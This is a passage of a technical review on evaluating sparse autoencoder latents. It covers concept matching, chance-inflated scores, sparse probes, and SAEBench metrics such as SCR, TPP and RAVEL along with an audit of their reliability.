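The researcher runs the labelled inputs through the network and reduces each feature's activity to one number per input, such as its highest activation on any token in a passage. If the metric needs a threshold, the researcher applies one to these numbers. The researcher then scores every feature against every concept and picks the best feature for each concept. Because that choice depends partly on luck, the researcher scores each chosen pair again on inputs not used to choose it and reports the second score.

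Picking the best feature for each concept shows whether the dictionary contains the concept, but we have to pick the best concept for each feature to see how much of the dictionary the labels can account for. If 100 of 10,000 features match 100 concepts perfectly, every concept has a match, but the other 9,900 features may have none.

The method goes back to *Network Dissection* (2017), in which Bau, Zhou and colleagues compared units of vision networks with concepts that annotators had labelled pixel by pixel in images. They scored each pair of unit and concept by intersection over union (IoU) across pixels. The later studies below use coarser labels, one for each film, image or passage.

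### Matching latents to film genres

Klenitskiy and colleagues studied a simple case, a recommender that predicts the next film a user will watch. They trained an SAE with 2,048 latents on one of its layers and scored every latent against 19 genres with Pearson correlation, AUROC and sensitivity (also called recall). For each genre, they selected the latent with the highest correlation. The table shows four genres and the average over all 19.

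| Genre | Share of data | Correlation | AUROC | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horror | 0.066 | 0.708 | 0.919 | 0.885 |
| Thriller | 0.278 | 0.378 | 0.714 | 0.525 |
| Mystery | 0.099 | 0.350 | 0.756 | 0.655 |
| Crime | 0.195 | 0.290 | 0.637 | 0.343 |
| Average | 0.151 | 0.438 | 0.750 | 0.571 |

Thriller and mystery have the same best latent, which shows especially clearly how AUROC can favour low precision. The latent has a higher AUROC for mystery but a higher correlation with thriller. It fires on 52.5% of the thrillers and 65.5% of the mysteries, but the thrillers it fires on make up 14.6% of all the data, while the mysteries it fires on make up only 6.5%. Its precision is therefore more than twice as high for thrillers, and at most 44% of its firings can be on mysteries.

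The best latents had an average correlation of 0.44, compared with 0.20 for the best neurons in the same layer. But the layer has only 64 neurons, so the SAE had 32 times as many candidates for each genre. This probably explains little of the gap, since the average hardly changed once the dictionary had more than 256 latents. The number of candidates can matter a great deal in a smaller test.

### How good the best meaningless feature looks

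Suppose a researcher has 50 inputs with a concept and 50 without it, and a feature that is unrelated to the concept. Its AUROC will be 0.5 on average, but will vary by chance. With P positives, N negatives and no ties, the standard deviation is

√[(P + N + 1) / (12PN)],

which is 0.058 for 50 of each. A single meaningless feature would thus rarely score above 0.62. But if the researcher tries 65,536 independent meaningless features, the best of them will on average be about 4.3 standard deviations above the mean, so its expected AUROC is about 0.5 + 4.3 × 0.058 = 0.75. That equals the average for the best film latents, although those come from a much larger test.

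This calculation assumes that chance AUROCs are normally distributed, that features are independent, and that they rarely give two inputs the same value. SAE latents violate the last two assumptions. Latents that tend to fire together act like a smaller number of independent ones, which lowers the expected maximum. Most latents are also zero on most inputs, and ties between zeros move AUROC towards 0.5. A latent that fires on only two of the 100 inputs can't get above 0.52, and no latent can reach 0.75 without firing on at least 25 of the 50 positives. For a dictionary of rare latents, 0.75 therefore overestimates the expected maximum. It is more realistic for neurons or other features that take a different value on every input.

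Testing the winning feature on a second split of the data solves the problem. A meaningless feature then has an expected AUROC of 0.5, because the researcher is testing one feature and not 65,536. A real match usually scores lower too, since it probably won partly by luck. If there are too few labels to split, the researcher can require a higher score. A Bonferroni correction divides the accepted error rate by the number of features tried, and it doesn't assume that the features are independent. For an error rate of 5%, it requires an AUROC of about 0.78 here. More labels also help. With 500 positives and 500 negatives, the best of 65,536 meaningless features would be expected to reach only about 0.58.

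### Concepts split across several latents

Choosing one latent per concept can also make a dictionary look worse than it is. When Klenitskiy and colleagues repeated their analysis on music, the best latent for pop correlated with the genre much less strongly than the best neuron did. They think pop is so broad that each latent covers only part of it.

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) allow several latents to match one concept. They used two human-annotated image collections. CUB contains bird photographs with 312 attributes, such as the colour of the upper parts or the pattern on the breast, and COCO contains everyday scenes with 80 kinds of object. They trained four types of SAE, with 128 to 4,096 latents, on the outputs of two pretrained vision models, CLIP and DINOv2. A latent counts as firing on an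 image if its activation is above zero.

Their one-to-one method matches each attribute to the latent with the highest F1. Their many-to-one method, Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit, builds a small group of latents and predicts the attribute when any of them fires. It repeatedly adds the latent that best matches the positive images not yet covered, then removes the images that latent covers, until the group's F1 stops improving or the group reaches a maximum size, normally three.

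They recommend choosing each latent by F0.5, a version of F1 that weights a false alarm four times as heavily as a miss. Suppose 100 images show dogs. One latent, for pets, fires on 95 of the dogs and also on 45 cats. A second fires on 60 of the dogs and a third on 35 other dogs, and neither fires on anything else. One-to-one matching picks the pet latent, with an F1 of 0.79. Matching pursuit with F0.5 picks the 60-dog latent first, since it makes no false alarms, and then the 35-dog latent, for a combined F1 of 0.97. If it used F1 to choose, it would start with the pet latent, and adding more latents couldn't remove the 45 false alarms on cats, so its F1 couldn't exceed 0.82.

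The larger a dictionary, the more likely it is to contain a good match by chance. Klotz and colleagues found that an untrained SAE's match scores rose steadily with its size on both collections. They correct for this by subtracting the untrained SAE's score from the trained one's, and don't report using separate splits to choose and score the matches. The correction is only approximate, because trained and untrained latents may fire at different rates and so may not be equally likely to match by chance.

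After the subtraction, matching pursuit consistently beat one-to-one matching. Adding the latents with the next highest individual F1 did much worse, because those latents tend to be redundant or irrelevant. For one SAE type with 2,048 latents on COCO, groups of ten chosen by individual F1 scored 0.16, compared with 0.40 for matching pursuit. On CUB, all the SAEs scored well below classifiers trained on the attribute labels. When the researchers allowed groups of up to 20 latents, half of the CUB attributes used five or fewer. They suggest that the SAE hasn't properly learned the few attributes that needed more than ten.

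The method can't recover every kind of split. Klotz and colleagues motivate it with a "striped belly" attribute that the SAE splits into one latent for stripes and one for the belly region. Predicting the attribute whenever *either* latent fires would include birds with striped wings or plain bellies. Identifying striped bellies requires *both* to fire, which the method never checks. It works better when a concept's latents cover different subtypes, like the dogs in the example.

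### Matches to something that accompanies the concept

A latent can match a label too well for chance to explain and still represent a different concept. On the COCO dataset, Klotz and colleagues found a latent that matched the label "sports ball". The four images that activated it most were all related to tennis, but one contained no visible ball. The latent seems to respond to tennis scenes, where balls are common.

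To detect such cases, they used an image-editing model to create pairs of images that differ in one labelled attribute. In 2,933 pairs of birds, the model replaced one attribute with another, such as a solid breast pattern with a spotted one. In 2,534 pairs of scenes, it removed an object. If the matches are right, the latents for the new attribute should start firing and those for the old one should stop. The score is the average change for added attributes minus the average change for removed ones, so a perfect score is 2 for birds and 1 for scenes.

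SAEs with better matching scores didn't always have better edit scores. For TopK SAEs trained on CLIP's outputs for the bird images, matching improved as the dictionary grew to 2,048 latents, but the edit score peaked early and then fell sharply. Across all the SAEs trained on CLIP, the two scores were positively correlated for birds, but for scenes the correlation was close to zero with matching pursuit and negative with one-to-one matching. Klotz and colleagues conclude that the two measures largely agree, which seems too strong given the results for scenes.

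The test is somewhat noisy. Even when an edit should have left an attribute alone, the latent matched to that attribute switched on or off 12% of the time for scenes and 21% of the time for birds. The rate for birds is high for attributes that weren't supposed to change, though the researchers consider both rates low. Some of these switches may come from imperfect edits. When annotators rechecked a sample of bird pairs that an automatic filter had passed, they rejected about 10%.

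*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, by Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), examines the same problem in text. Several earlier studies had looked for latents that are more active on step-by-step reasoning than on other text, and called them reasoning features. Ma and colleagues repeated the search with 1,000 passages from each of two reasoning collections (mathematics problems and general questions) and 1,000 passages of ordinary web text. They took each latent's highest activation in each passage and kept the 100 latents with the highest *Cohen's d*, which is the average for reasoning passages minus the average for ordinary ones, divided by their pooled standard deviation. Ranking by AUROC led to similar conclusions.

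In the main experiments, on three models, the average d of the top 100 latents was between 0.68 and 1.04. These values are too high to be due to luck, since with 1,000 passages of each kind, the best of 16,384 independent meaningless latents (the usual dictionary size in these experiments) would have an expected AUROC of only about 0.55 and a d below 0.2. Testing on a second split wouldn't show whether the latents respond to reasoning or just to its typical words, such as "wait" and "therefore", because any new reasoning passages would contain the same words.

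Ma and colleagues therefore found the tokens and short phrases that most activated each of the 100 latents on reasoning passages. They inserted a few of these into web text in several ways, such as putting three tokens at the start or scattering them. If this raised the latent's activation by an effect size (d) of at least 0.2, they counted the latent as at least weakly driven by tokens.

Between 45% and 90% of the latents met this standard, depending on the model, layer and collection. In two older Gemma-2 models, the lowest share was 43%. These figures include weak effects, and each latent is classified by whichever way of inserting the words worked best, which makes a positive result more likely. With a stricter cutoff of 0.8, the share was between 23% and 66% in the main experiments and below 10% in the Gemma-2 models. Surface words strongly drive many of the supposed reasoning latents,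 but the share varies widely between models.

A second test covered at most 20 of the remaining latents for each combination of model, layer and collection. The language model Gemini 3 Pro generated a hypothesis about what activated each latent. It then wrote text that contained no reasoning but was meant to activate the latent, and paraphrased the reasoning passages that activated it most strongly to try to stop them from doing so. It had up to ten rounds to find three successful examples of each kind. None of the 248 latents in the main experiments, or the 117 from other models, qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases that open an explanation, such as "Let's break down", or to formal academic wording.

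This second test is demanding because, under its definition, a genuine reasoning feature is a single latent that responds to reasoning in any wording and to nothing that merely resembles it. Ten rounds of deliberate search might also find counterexamples to many useful but imperfect features. Running the same procedure on latents with a well-established meaning would show how often it rejects a good one. Ma and colleagues don't claim that SAEs contain no information about reasoning, which could be spread over many latents.

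They also offer a mathematical explanation of why an SAE might learn the typical words and miss the reasoning. In their simplified model, the activation vector for reasoning text is

h = a·v₁ + b·g,

where v₁ is the direction of a recurring cue such as "wait", and g is a random vector that spreads evenly over m other directions and has an average squared length of 1. It stands for all the ways in which reasoning can vary. Even if the SAE's dictionary contains every one of these directions, a sparsity penalty λ shrinks each coefficient by λ/2 and sets those smaller than λ/2 to zero. The cue has one large coefficient, which survives, but the rest is divided into m small ones, which mostly don't. With a = b = 1, m = 100 and λ = 0.5, the latents keep 56% of the cue's squared length but only about 0.2% of the rest. Real reasoning may not be spread out so evenly, so the model shows only that this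 can happen.

### Concepts missing from the labels

A feature can also score badly because nobody labelled what it represents. Klenitskiy and colleagues found latents for Japanese animation, non-English films, films from the 1980s and the *Star Wars* series. None of these is a genre, so a search limited to the 19 genres would find a weak match or none. They also found separate latents for *Episode I* and *Episode IV*, neither of which responded to the other film.

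Labels can also be finer than the features, or wrong. Klotz and colleagues matched a group of latents to "orange upper parts", but three of the four images that activated the group most were labelled as lacking this trait. The birds in those images had orange undersides. The latents had apparently responded to the colour regardless of its position, and the score counted this as an error. In another case, the group correctly identified a bird with a striped breast that the annotators had failed to label. A low match score therefore doesn't prove that a feature is meaningless. A high score is more informative, if it stays high on new inputs and on edits like those described above.

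### Synthetic data with a complete set of labels

With artificial data, researchers know every true feature, so missing or mistaken labels can't cause a low score. Section 1 described one such experiment, with 3,200 known directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a larger and more realistic one, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Each feature is a direction, and each artificial activation vector is a constant plus a weighted sum of the active features, about 34 on average. Firing rates range from 0.4 down to 0.0005, and most features are rare. Some tend to fire together. About two thirds belong to hierarchies, in which a specific feature such as "dog" can fire only if a general one such as "animal" does, and features that share a parent can't fire together.

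They trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on this data. They matched each latent to the true feature with the closest direction, then calculated F1 between the firings of the two. Matching by direction inflates the score less than picking the feature with the highest F1 would. Several latents may match the same feature, so they also reported how many different features the latents covered.

Matryoshka SAEs scored best, with an average F1 of about 0.88, even though their reconstruction was poor. These SAEs must also reconstruct the activations from smaller subsets of their latents. Allowing more latents to be active at once raised recall and lowered precision. Linear classifiers trained on the true labels had an average F1 of 0.974, so the activations contain most of the information that the latents fail to capture. The two averages aren't fully comparable, because the classifiers covered only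 the 4,096 most common features and each had its own tuned threshold, while a latent counted as firing whenever it was above zero. The classifiers missed about 3% of the true firings, even though their average AUROC of 0.9999 suggests almost perfect detection.

An average over latents also leaves out the features that no latent matches. With 4,096 latents and 16,384 features, at least three quarters of the features have no latent of their own. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this ratio because they expect SAEs for real language models to have fewer latents than there are features. They consider this shortage, which encourages latents to mix several features, part of the problem that SAEs should solve.

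Chanin and Garriga-Alonso designed their data to be an easy case, in which every concept is a single direction, as SAEs assume. An SAE that mixes up features on this data is unlikely to do better on a language model. An SAE that does well on it may still fail on a language model, because some concepts in real networks may not be single directions, and nobody knows how many features a real network has or how strongly they overlap. They therefore recommend using the benchmark alongside tests on real models.

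## Training small classifiers on a few features

If an SAE splits a concept across several latents, no single latent matches the concept well. The either-or groups in the previous section recover only some of these splits. A *sparse probe* is more flexible. It is a small classifier that takes the activations of k latents and learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each.

### Building a sparse probe

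1. *Label the inputs.* The researcher collects passages with and without the concept and sets some aside for testing.
2. *Record the latents.* Each latent needs one number per passage, such as its activation on the last token or its average over all tokens.
3. *Select k latents.* For each latent, the researcher subtracts its average on training passages without the concept from its average on those with it, and keeps the k latents with the largest differences in either direction.
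4. *Fit a logistic regression.* If z₁, …, z_k are the selected activations, the classifier predicts the concept with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + w₁z₁ + … + w_kz_k))), and training sets the weights w and the offset b.
5. *Test on the passages set aside.*

Step 3 must use only the training passages, because the best of thousands of latents will look good partly by luck. Like the mean activation difference in section 2, the selection rule depends on the scale of the activations, so a latent with large activations can displace a more accurate one with small activations. Karvonen and colleagues use this rule in SAEBench because earlier work found it about as good as more complicated rules.

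### One latent or sixteen

With k = 1, the probe can only rescale one latent, so it ranks the passages in the same order as the latent, or in reverse order if the weight is negative. A high score means the dictionary contains one latent that a person could inspect and name.

With k = 16, the probe can succeed even if no such latent exists. Suppose 16 latents are each slightly more active when the concept is present, with an effect size of 0.5 and an AUROC of only 0.64. If the latents are independent and normally distributed, adding them up gives an effect size of 0.5 × √16 = 2 and an AUROC of 0.92. Real latents are neither independent nor normal, but a probe can still combine many weak signals.

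In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) trained probes on several kinds of dictionary for CLIP, an image model. One SAE variant, iSAE, had an average AUPRC of 0.24 with one latent, while the other dictionaries scored between 0.42 and 0.52. With five latents, iSAE reached 0.50 and overtook a Matryoshka SAE, which scored 0.46. Reporting only the five-latent results would hide how poorly iSAE's individual latents match the classes.

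### What a good probe leaves open

A good probe shows that the activations contain information that predicts the label, but that information may be about something else that happens to accompany the label. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found a latent that distinguished ChatGPT's writing from human writing with an AUROC of 0.82. The latent fired mainly on punctuation, and in that dataset the ChatGPT texts tended to end in a full stop and the human texts in a space.

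Even if the probe has found the right concept, the model may not use it. A layer can contain information that no later layer uses, and a probe trained to detect that information will still find it. To show that the model uses a latent, a researcher has to change the latent and see whether the model's output changes.

SAEBench includes a test of this kind, called RAVEL. Karvonen and colleagues give the example prompts "Paris is in the country of" and "People in Paris speak the language". They copy the values of selected latents from the word "Tokyo" to the word "Paris" and let the model complete each prompt. If the latents represent only the country, the model should complete the first prompt with "Japan" but still complete the second with "French". The *cause* score measures how often the intended attribute changes, the *isolation* score measures how often the other attributes stay the same,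 and the final score is their average.

### SAE probes against ordinary probes

A researcher who only wants a good classifier can train it on the whole activation vector instead of the SAE's latents. The SAE computes its latents from that vector, so they can't contain information that the vector lacks. A classifier trained on the latents could still do better if they made the concept easier to learn, for instance from very few examples. Kantamneni and colleagues looked for such an advantage.

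The study used 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline appeared on a front page, whether one sentence implies another, or whether an athlete plays basketball. The main experiments used layer 20 of the language model Gemma-2-9B and SAEs with about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million latents. The SAE probes were logistic regressions on 16 or 128 latents. The ordinary probes, which all used the last token's activations, included logistic regression, nearest neighbours, decision trees and small neural networks.

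Kantamneni and colleagues picked whichever method did best on validation data, as a practitioner would, and then measured its AUROC on separate test data. They did this once with only ordinary probes available and once with SAE probes added. If SAE probes are useful, adding them should raise the average AUROC. They chose methods on validation data because picking the best of many SAE probes by their test scores would have favoured the SAEs.

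- *Plenty of balanced data.* With up to 1,024 training examples, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly.
- *Scarce data.* With between 2 and 1,024 examples, adding SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement at any size.
- *Unequal classes.* The result was the same when positives made up anywhere from 5% to 95% of the data.
- *Wrong labels.* Validation scores become unreliable when some labels are wrong, so they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The SAE probe did no better with up to half of the labels corrupted.
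- *Changed inputs.* On eight tasks, they altered the test data, for example by translating it. SAE probes often generalised worse than logistic regression.

One latent helps to explain the last result. Its AUROC for detecting the phrase "living room" was 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on their French translations. It didn't respond to the French phrase at all. From the English data alone, one could not tell whether the latent represented living rooms or just the English words for them.

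An earlier study by Anthropic researchers found a slight advantage on a single dataset for SAE probes that used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the passage. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their tasks, SAE probes beat the last-token baseline 19.6% of the time, up from 2.2%. They then let the ordinary probes combine tokens too, by learning which ones to attend to, and the SAE probes' win rate fell to 8.7%. More than half of the SAE probes' wins had therefore come from comparing a method that uses the whole passage with one that uses only its last token.

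Newer types of SAE scored slightly higher, but the trend was not statistically significant. Latents may still be useful units of analysis. On Gemma-2-2B, Karvonen and colleagues found that every SAE clearly outperformed probes restricted to the same number of raw activation entries. A latent therefore tends to match a concept better than a single activation entry does, although a probe on the whole activation vector outperforms both.

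### Discovery before there is a label

Unlike an ordinary probe, an SAE needs no labels, so it can produce latents before anyone has decided what to look for. The film recommender in the previous section had latents for Japanese animation and the *Star Wars* series, which nobody had labelled. Researchers can therefore use latents to find out what to classify, even though SAE probes are not the best classifiers. Kantamneni and colleagues grant that a sparse probe has some advantage here, because it splits a decision into several latents that a researcher can inspect one by one.

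They also provide two small case studies. One is the punctuation latent, and the other concerns CoLA, a standard collection of sentences that linguists have labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent fired on ungrammatical text, and many of the sentences where it didn't match the labels did look ungrammatical. Three language models then voted on 1,000 sentences, and their votes differed from 25% of the labels. The latent was about as accurate overall as an ordinary probe when measured against these votes. It did considerably better on the sentences with apparently wrong labels, so it must have done worse on the others. The votes aren't a perfect standard, since human speakers in an earlier check disagreed with only 13% of the labels.

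Kantamneni and colleagues point out that ordinary probes could have revealed both problems. Logistic regression flagged many of the same mislabelled sentences, and when they ran the ChatGPT detector on 2.8 million tokens of general text, it was most active on punctuation. But they first noticed both problems through a latent, and tried the ordinary probes afterwards, when they knew what to look for. Their results show that ordinary probes can confirm such problems, but not how often someone using only ordinary probes would find them.

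The evidence from 2026 is also mixed. Choi and colleagues developed ConSDL, a method that replaces the SAE's encoder with a separate optimisation for each input, so that repeated training runs produce more similar dictionaries. On CLIP, about 9,000 of its latents reappeared in other runs, compared with about 4,000 for a standard SAE. Where the standard SAE had one latent for beer bottles, ConSDL had several, for details such as bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses. Yet probes using five latents had the same average AUPRC, 0.55, with both dictionaries. A probe for the broad class isn't scored on such details, though they might be what a researcher hoped to discover. These are selected examples, and Choi and colleagues didn't test whether the finer latents led anyone to a conclusion they would otherwise have missed.

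Two 2026 results from the previous section are evidence against relying on SAE latents alone. In one, trained classifiers beat the latents on bird attributes. In the other, many supposed reasoning latents responded to words typical of reasoning text. A latent can suggest a hypothesis, but the researcher must still test it on new data.

### Removing latents from a classifier

SAEBench also has two metrics that switch latents off and measure the effect on a classifier. In both, Karvonen and colleagues subtract the selected latents' contribution from the activation vector and leave the rest unchanged.

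*Spurious Correlation Removal* (SCR), which section 1 mentioned, starts with a deliberately biased classifier. For example, they train it to distinguish professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses, so it can rely on gender. They then find the N latents that contribute most to a separate gender classifier, remove them, and test the biased classifier on men and women from both professions. The score is

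SCR = (accuracy after removal − biased accuracy) / (best accuracy − biased accuracy),

where the best accuracy comes from a classifier trained on balanced data. If the biased classifier gets 60% right, the unbiased one 95%, and removal raises the first to 74%, SCR is 14/35 = 0.40.

*Targeted Probe Perturbation* (TPP) uses several classes, such as five professions, with one classifier for each. Removing the N latents that matter most for dentists should damage the dentist classifier and leave the others alone. The score is

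TPP = average accuracy drop for the targeted class − average drop for the other classes.

If the dentist classifier loses 25 percentage points and the others lose 3 on average, the score is 0.22.

These metrics are meant to test whether a small group of latents contains all of a concept and nothing else. They test more than an ordinary sparse probe does, but they measure the effect on a classifier that the researcher trained. Unlike RAVEL, they don't show whether the language model itself uses the latents.

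### How much the scores vary by chance

SAEBench has become the standard way to compare SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examines six SAEBench metrics. Two are sparse probes. The older covers 35 tasks from five datasets, and the newer uses the 113 tasks of Kantamneni and colleagues. The other four are SCR, TPP, RAVEL, and a test in which a judge uses explanations of latents to predict where they fire.

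Chanin evaluated one published SAE for Gemma-2-2B five times with different random seeds, so any variation in the scores came from the metric. If s is the standard deviation of the five scores, the difference between two single scores has a standard deviation of s√2. Because five runs give only a rough estimate of s, Chanin multiplied s√2 by 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96. The smallest difference that counts as reliable at the 95% level is therefore about 3.93s.

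| Metric | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| 113-task probe, k = 1 | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| 113-task probe, k = 5 | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Five-dataset probe, k = 1 | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Five-dataset probe, k = 5 | 0.852 | 0.012 |
| Explanation test | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL, average of cause and isolation | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | 0.351 | 0.086 |
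| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.083 |
| TPP, 500 latents removed | 0.345 | 0.039 |

On the older probe with k = 1, a gap of 0.03 between two SAEs could easily be noise, but on the newer one a gap of 0.005 is reliable. For TPP with 50 latents, the smallest reliable difference is nearly as large as the score itself. RAVEL's average score varied little even though its cause and isolation scores each had a standard deviation of almost 0.02, so the two must have moved in opposite directions.

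These thresholds vary between SAEs. On an SAE for Llama-3.1-8B, both probes had a standard deviation of about 0.003 at k = 1, so the newer probe had no advantage and its threshold would be about 0.012. Averaging several runs lowers the threshold. Chanin's formula gives about 2.3s for three runs of each SAE and 1.5s for five, although the paper lists 1.6s and 1.0s.

### Agreement with known quality

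A metric can give consistent results and still measure the wrong thing. To test whether metrics track true quality, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench, the artificial data with known features from the previous section. The main measure of true quality pairs latents with true directions one to one and averages the cosine similarity of the pairs, so a perfect SAE scores 1. A good metric should rank the SAEs in roughly the same order as this measure does.

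Chanin built an artificial version of each task, such as detecting whether a particular true feature is active. Some tasks involved only the 4,096 most common features, which an SAE with 4,096 latents could be expected to learn. The control tasks involved rarer features that it probably hadn't learned. A valid metric should not correlate with true quality on the control tasks. The table shows each metric's rank correlation with true quality, for probes with k = 1, 4 and 16 and for TPP and SCR with 10, 100 and 500 latents removed.

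| Task | Fewest latents | Middle | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe for one common feature | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Probe for a mix of common and rare features | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| Probe for one rare feature (control) | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| TPP, common features | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| TPP, rare features (control) | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| SCR, common features | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

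Sparse probing does reasonably well here, but its scores can approach the maximum while SAEs still differ in quality. With k = 16, probes on almost every trained SAE detected single common features with an accuracy above 0.99, although the SAEs' true quality ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A classifier with sixteen latents can compensate for the faults of each one. The problem may be smaller at k = 1, the setting that Karvonen and colleagues emphasise.

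Probe scores are also a poor guide to whether latents fire at the right times. Chanin measured this separately, using the F1 score between each latent's firings and those of its best-matching true feature. For single common features at k = 16, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and this F1 was −0.22. The classifier learns its own threshold for each latent, so weak firing on many irrelevant inputs doesn't lower a latent's probe score. Chanin counts a metric as successful if it agrees with either measure of quality, but F1 is more relevant for someone who wants to know what a latent's firing means.

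Sparse probes also don't examine the decoder. Chanin shuffled a real SAE's decoder so that each latent got another latent's direction. The newer probe's score stayed at 0.881, and the older one's went from 0.858 to 0.857. But SCR fell from 0.208 to about zero, and RAVEL fell from 0.697 to 0.290. A sparse probe may therefore identify a latent that reliably detects a concept but whose decoder direction is unrelated to it.

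### Telling similar SAEs apart

Researchers mostly use benchmarks to choose between SAEs that differ in one setting. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed only in how many smaller dictionaries each training step sampled. He trained each version three times with different seeds and measured every metric at several points in training.

For the newer probe with k = 1, differences between the versions accounted for 27% of the variation in scores, differences between training seeds for 8%, and changes during training for 65%. For the older probe, the versions accounted for 5% and the seeds for 71%. Chanin simulated pure noise and found that the versions' share would almost never exceed 20% by chance. It exceeded 20% for seven of 34 scores: four basic measures such as reconstruction error, the newer probe with k = 1 and k = 5, and RAVEL's average.

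The newer probe detects some difference between the versions, but not enough to rank them clearly from one training run. The thresholds in the noise table cover only repeated evaluations of the same SAE, so they don't help with this ranking. Two SAEs can differ by more than 0.004 just because their training started from different random weights.

It is hard to say how far the metrics are at fault, because the four versions may be about equally good, in which case a metric should not separate them. Reconstruction error ranked them in the same order for every seed, but better reconstruction does not guarantee more meaningful latents (see section 1). Chanin's other comparison partly avoids this problem because it used two types of SAE at two sparsity levels. In that comparison, the newer probe separated the SAEs better than every other metric except the basic measures of reconstruction and model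 behaviour.

### Why the audit advises against SCR and TPP

Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both TPP and SCR. TPP with 10 latents did not correlate with true quality on common features, and it correlated better with quality on the rare features that served as a control. SCR with 10 latents correlated fairly well with true quality (0.65), but it gave an SAE constructed from the true features a lower score than 11 of the 35 trained ones. When SCR removed 50 or more latents, better SAEs tended to score worse.

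Both metrics can also fall as training continues. With at least 50 latents removed, TPP fell for all four SAEs in the comparison of different types. With 10 removed, TPP rose for all four, but SCR fell for two of them. In one of those two, SCR fell by 0.065 per billion training tokens over a run of 1.5 billion. Chanin takes this as a sign that the metrics are broken, assuming that training improves an SAE. This assumption is usually reasonable, but training for sparsity can cause feature absorption, so an SAE could in principle get worse at separating concepts while its reconstruction improves. The synthetic results are stronger evidence against the metrics, because the true quality of those SAEs is known.

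Some of the failures occur at settings that the metrics' inventors already distrusted. Karvonen and colleagues based their main results on 20 removed latents and reported that the ranking of SAE types was stable from 5 to 50 but broke down at 500. SCR's correlation of −0.64 at 500 latents is therefore weak evidence about normal use. The choice of setting doesn't account for TPP's failure at 10 latents, which is within the stable range, or explain why SCR ranks a perfect SAE so low.

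Chanin reports that SCR's correlation with true quality ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 when he changed the artificial data. Each value comes from only five trained SAEs, so it is very imprecise. The audit's experiments on training used only Gemma-2-2B, three seeds per version are barely enough to separate the sources of variation, and the shorter runs may not have converged. The explanation test and RAVEL couldn't be checked on artificial data because they need real language or a real model. Chanin co-authored both SAEBench and the synthetic benchmark, so the audit is not an outside review, though its harshest conclusions are about a suite he helped build.

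Dropping SCR and TPP would leave RAVEL as the only one of the six metrics that detects a shuffled decoder, and SAEBench's version of RAVEL works only with data prepared for Gemma-2-2B.

### AUROC or AUPRC for a probe

The probe results above use three different metrics. Chanin reports accuracy, and Kantamneni and colleagues report AUROC even when only 5% of the examples are positive. At such low base rates, AUROC is barely affected by false alarms. Their finding that SAE probes don't help with unequal classes is therefore about the ranking as a whole, and comparing the probes by AUPRC could give a different result.

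Choi and colleagues use AUPRC for vision, averaged over six image classification datasets, and AUROC for language, across the 113 tasks.

| Dictionary | CLIP, AUPRC, k = 1 | CLIP, AUPRC, k = 5 | GPT-2, AUROC, k = 1 | GPT-2, AUROC, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| TopK | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Matryoshka | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
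| iSAE | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| ConSDL | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.79 |

The 0.74 for GPT-2 is an AUROC and the 0.52 for CLIP is an AUPRC, so the higher number doesn't show that latents detect concepts better in GPT-2. Chance is 0.5 for AUROC, which puts 0.74 about halfway between chance and a perfect score. For AUPRC, chance is the base rate, which is 0.01 for one class out of 100 equally common ones.

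For such a class, a latent that fires on 90% of its images and 2% of all others has an AUROC of 0.94 but an AUPRC of only 0.28. So a vision probe with an AUPRC of 0.5 may rank images very well.

The ranking of the dictionaries also differs. The matching-pursuit SAE is the best on CLIP with five latents and the worst on GPT-2. iSAE is weak at k = 1 on both image models that Choi and colleagues tested but on neither language model. The metric may contribute to these differences, but so may the models and the tasks. Reporting both metrics for every task would be the simplest way to find out.

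## Testing a written explanation by prediction

Matching and probing need a concept that is already labelled. Most latents in a large dictionary have no label, so researchers use a language model to write a possible explanation of what each one responds to, then test that explanation on new passages.

### From firing passages to a score

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) presents a three-step pipeline that SAEBench later adapted.

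1. *Collect passages.* They ran 10 million tokens of general text through a model and recorded where each latent fired.
2. *Write an explanation.* For each latent, a language model called the explainer reads 40 passages of 32 tokens in which the latent fires. Markers show the firing tokens, and a list after each passage gives their activations. The explainer writes a short description of what the passages have in common.
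3. *Predict.* The judge reads the explanation and predicts the latent's behaviour on other passages. In their main comparisons, the latent fired in 100 of these passages and not in another 100. The firing passages came in equal numbers from ten bands of activation strength, from the weakest tenth of firings to the strongest.

A latent gets a good score only if it responds to something that a short text can describe, the explainer finds it, and the judge applies the description correctly. A low score doesn't show which of these failed.

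Some latents fire too rarely for this procedure. In an SAE with 131,000 latents for the language model Gemma-2-9B, about 30% fired no more than 200 times in the 10 million tokens, and half of those never fired. Text closer to the SAE's training data reduced the two shares to 15% and 1%. The procedure also uses short passages, so a latent that depends on something several paragraphs back will probably get a poor explanation.

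### Simulation

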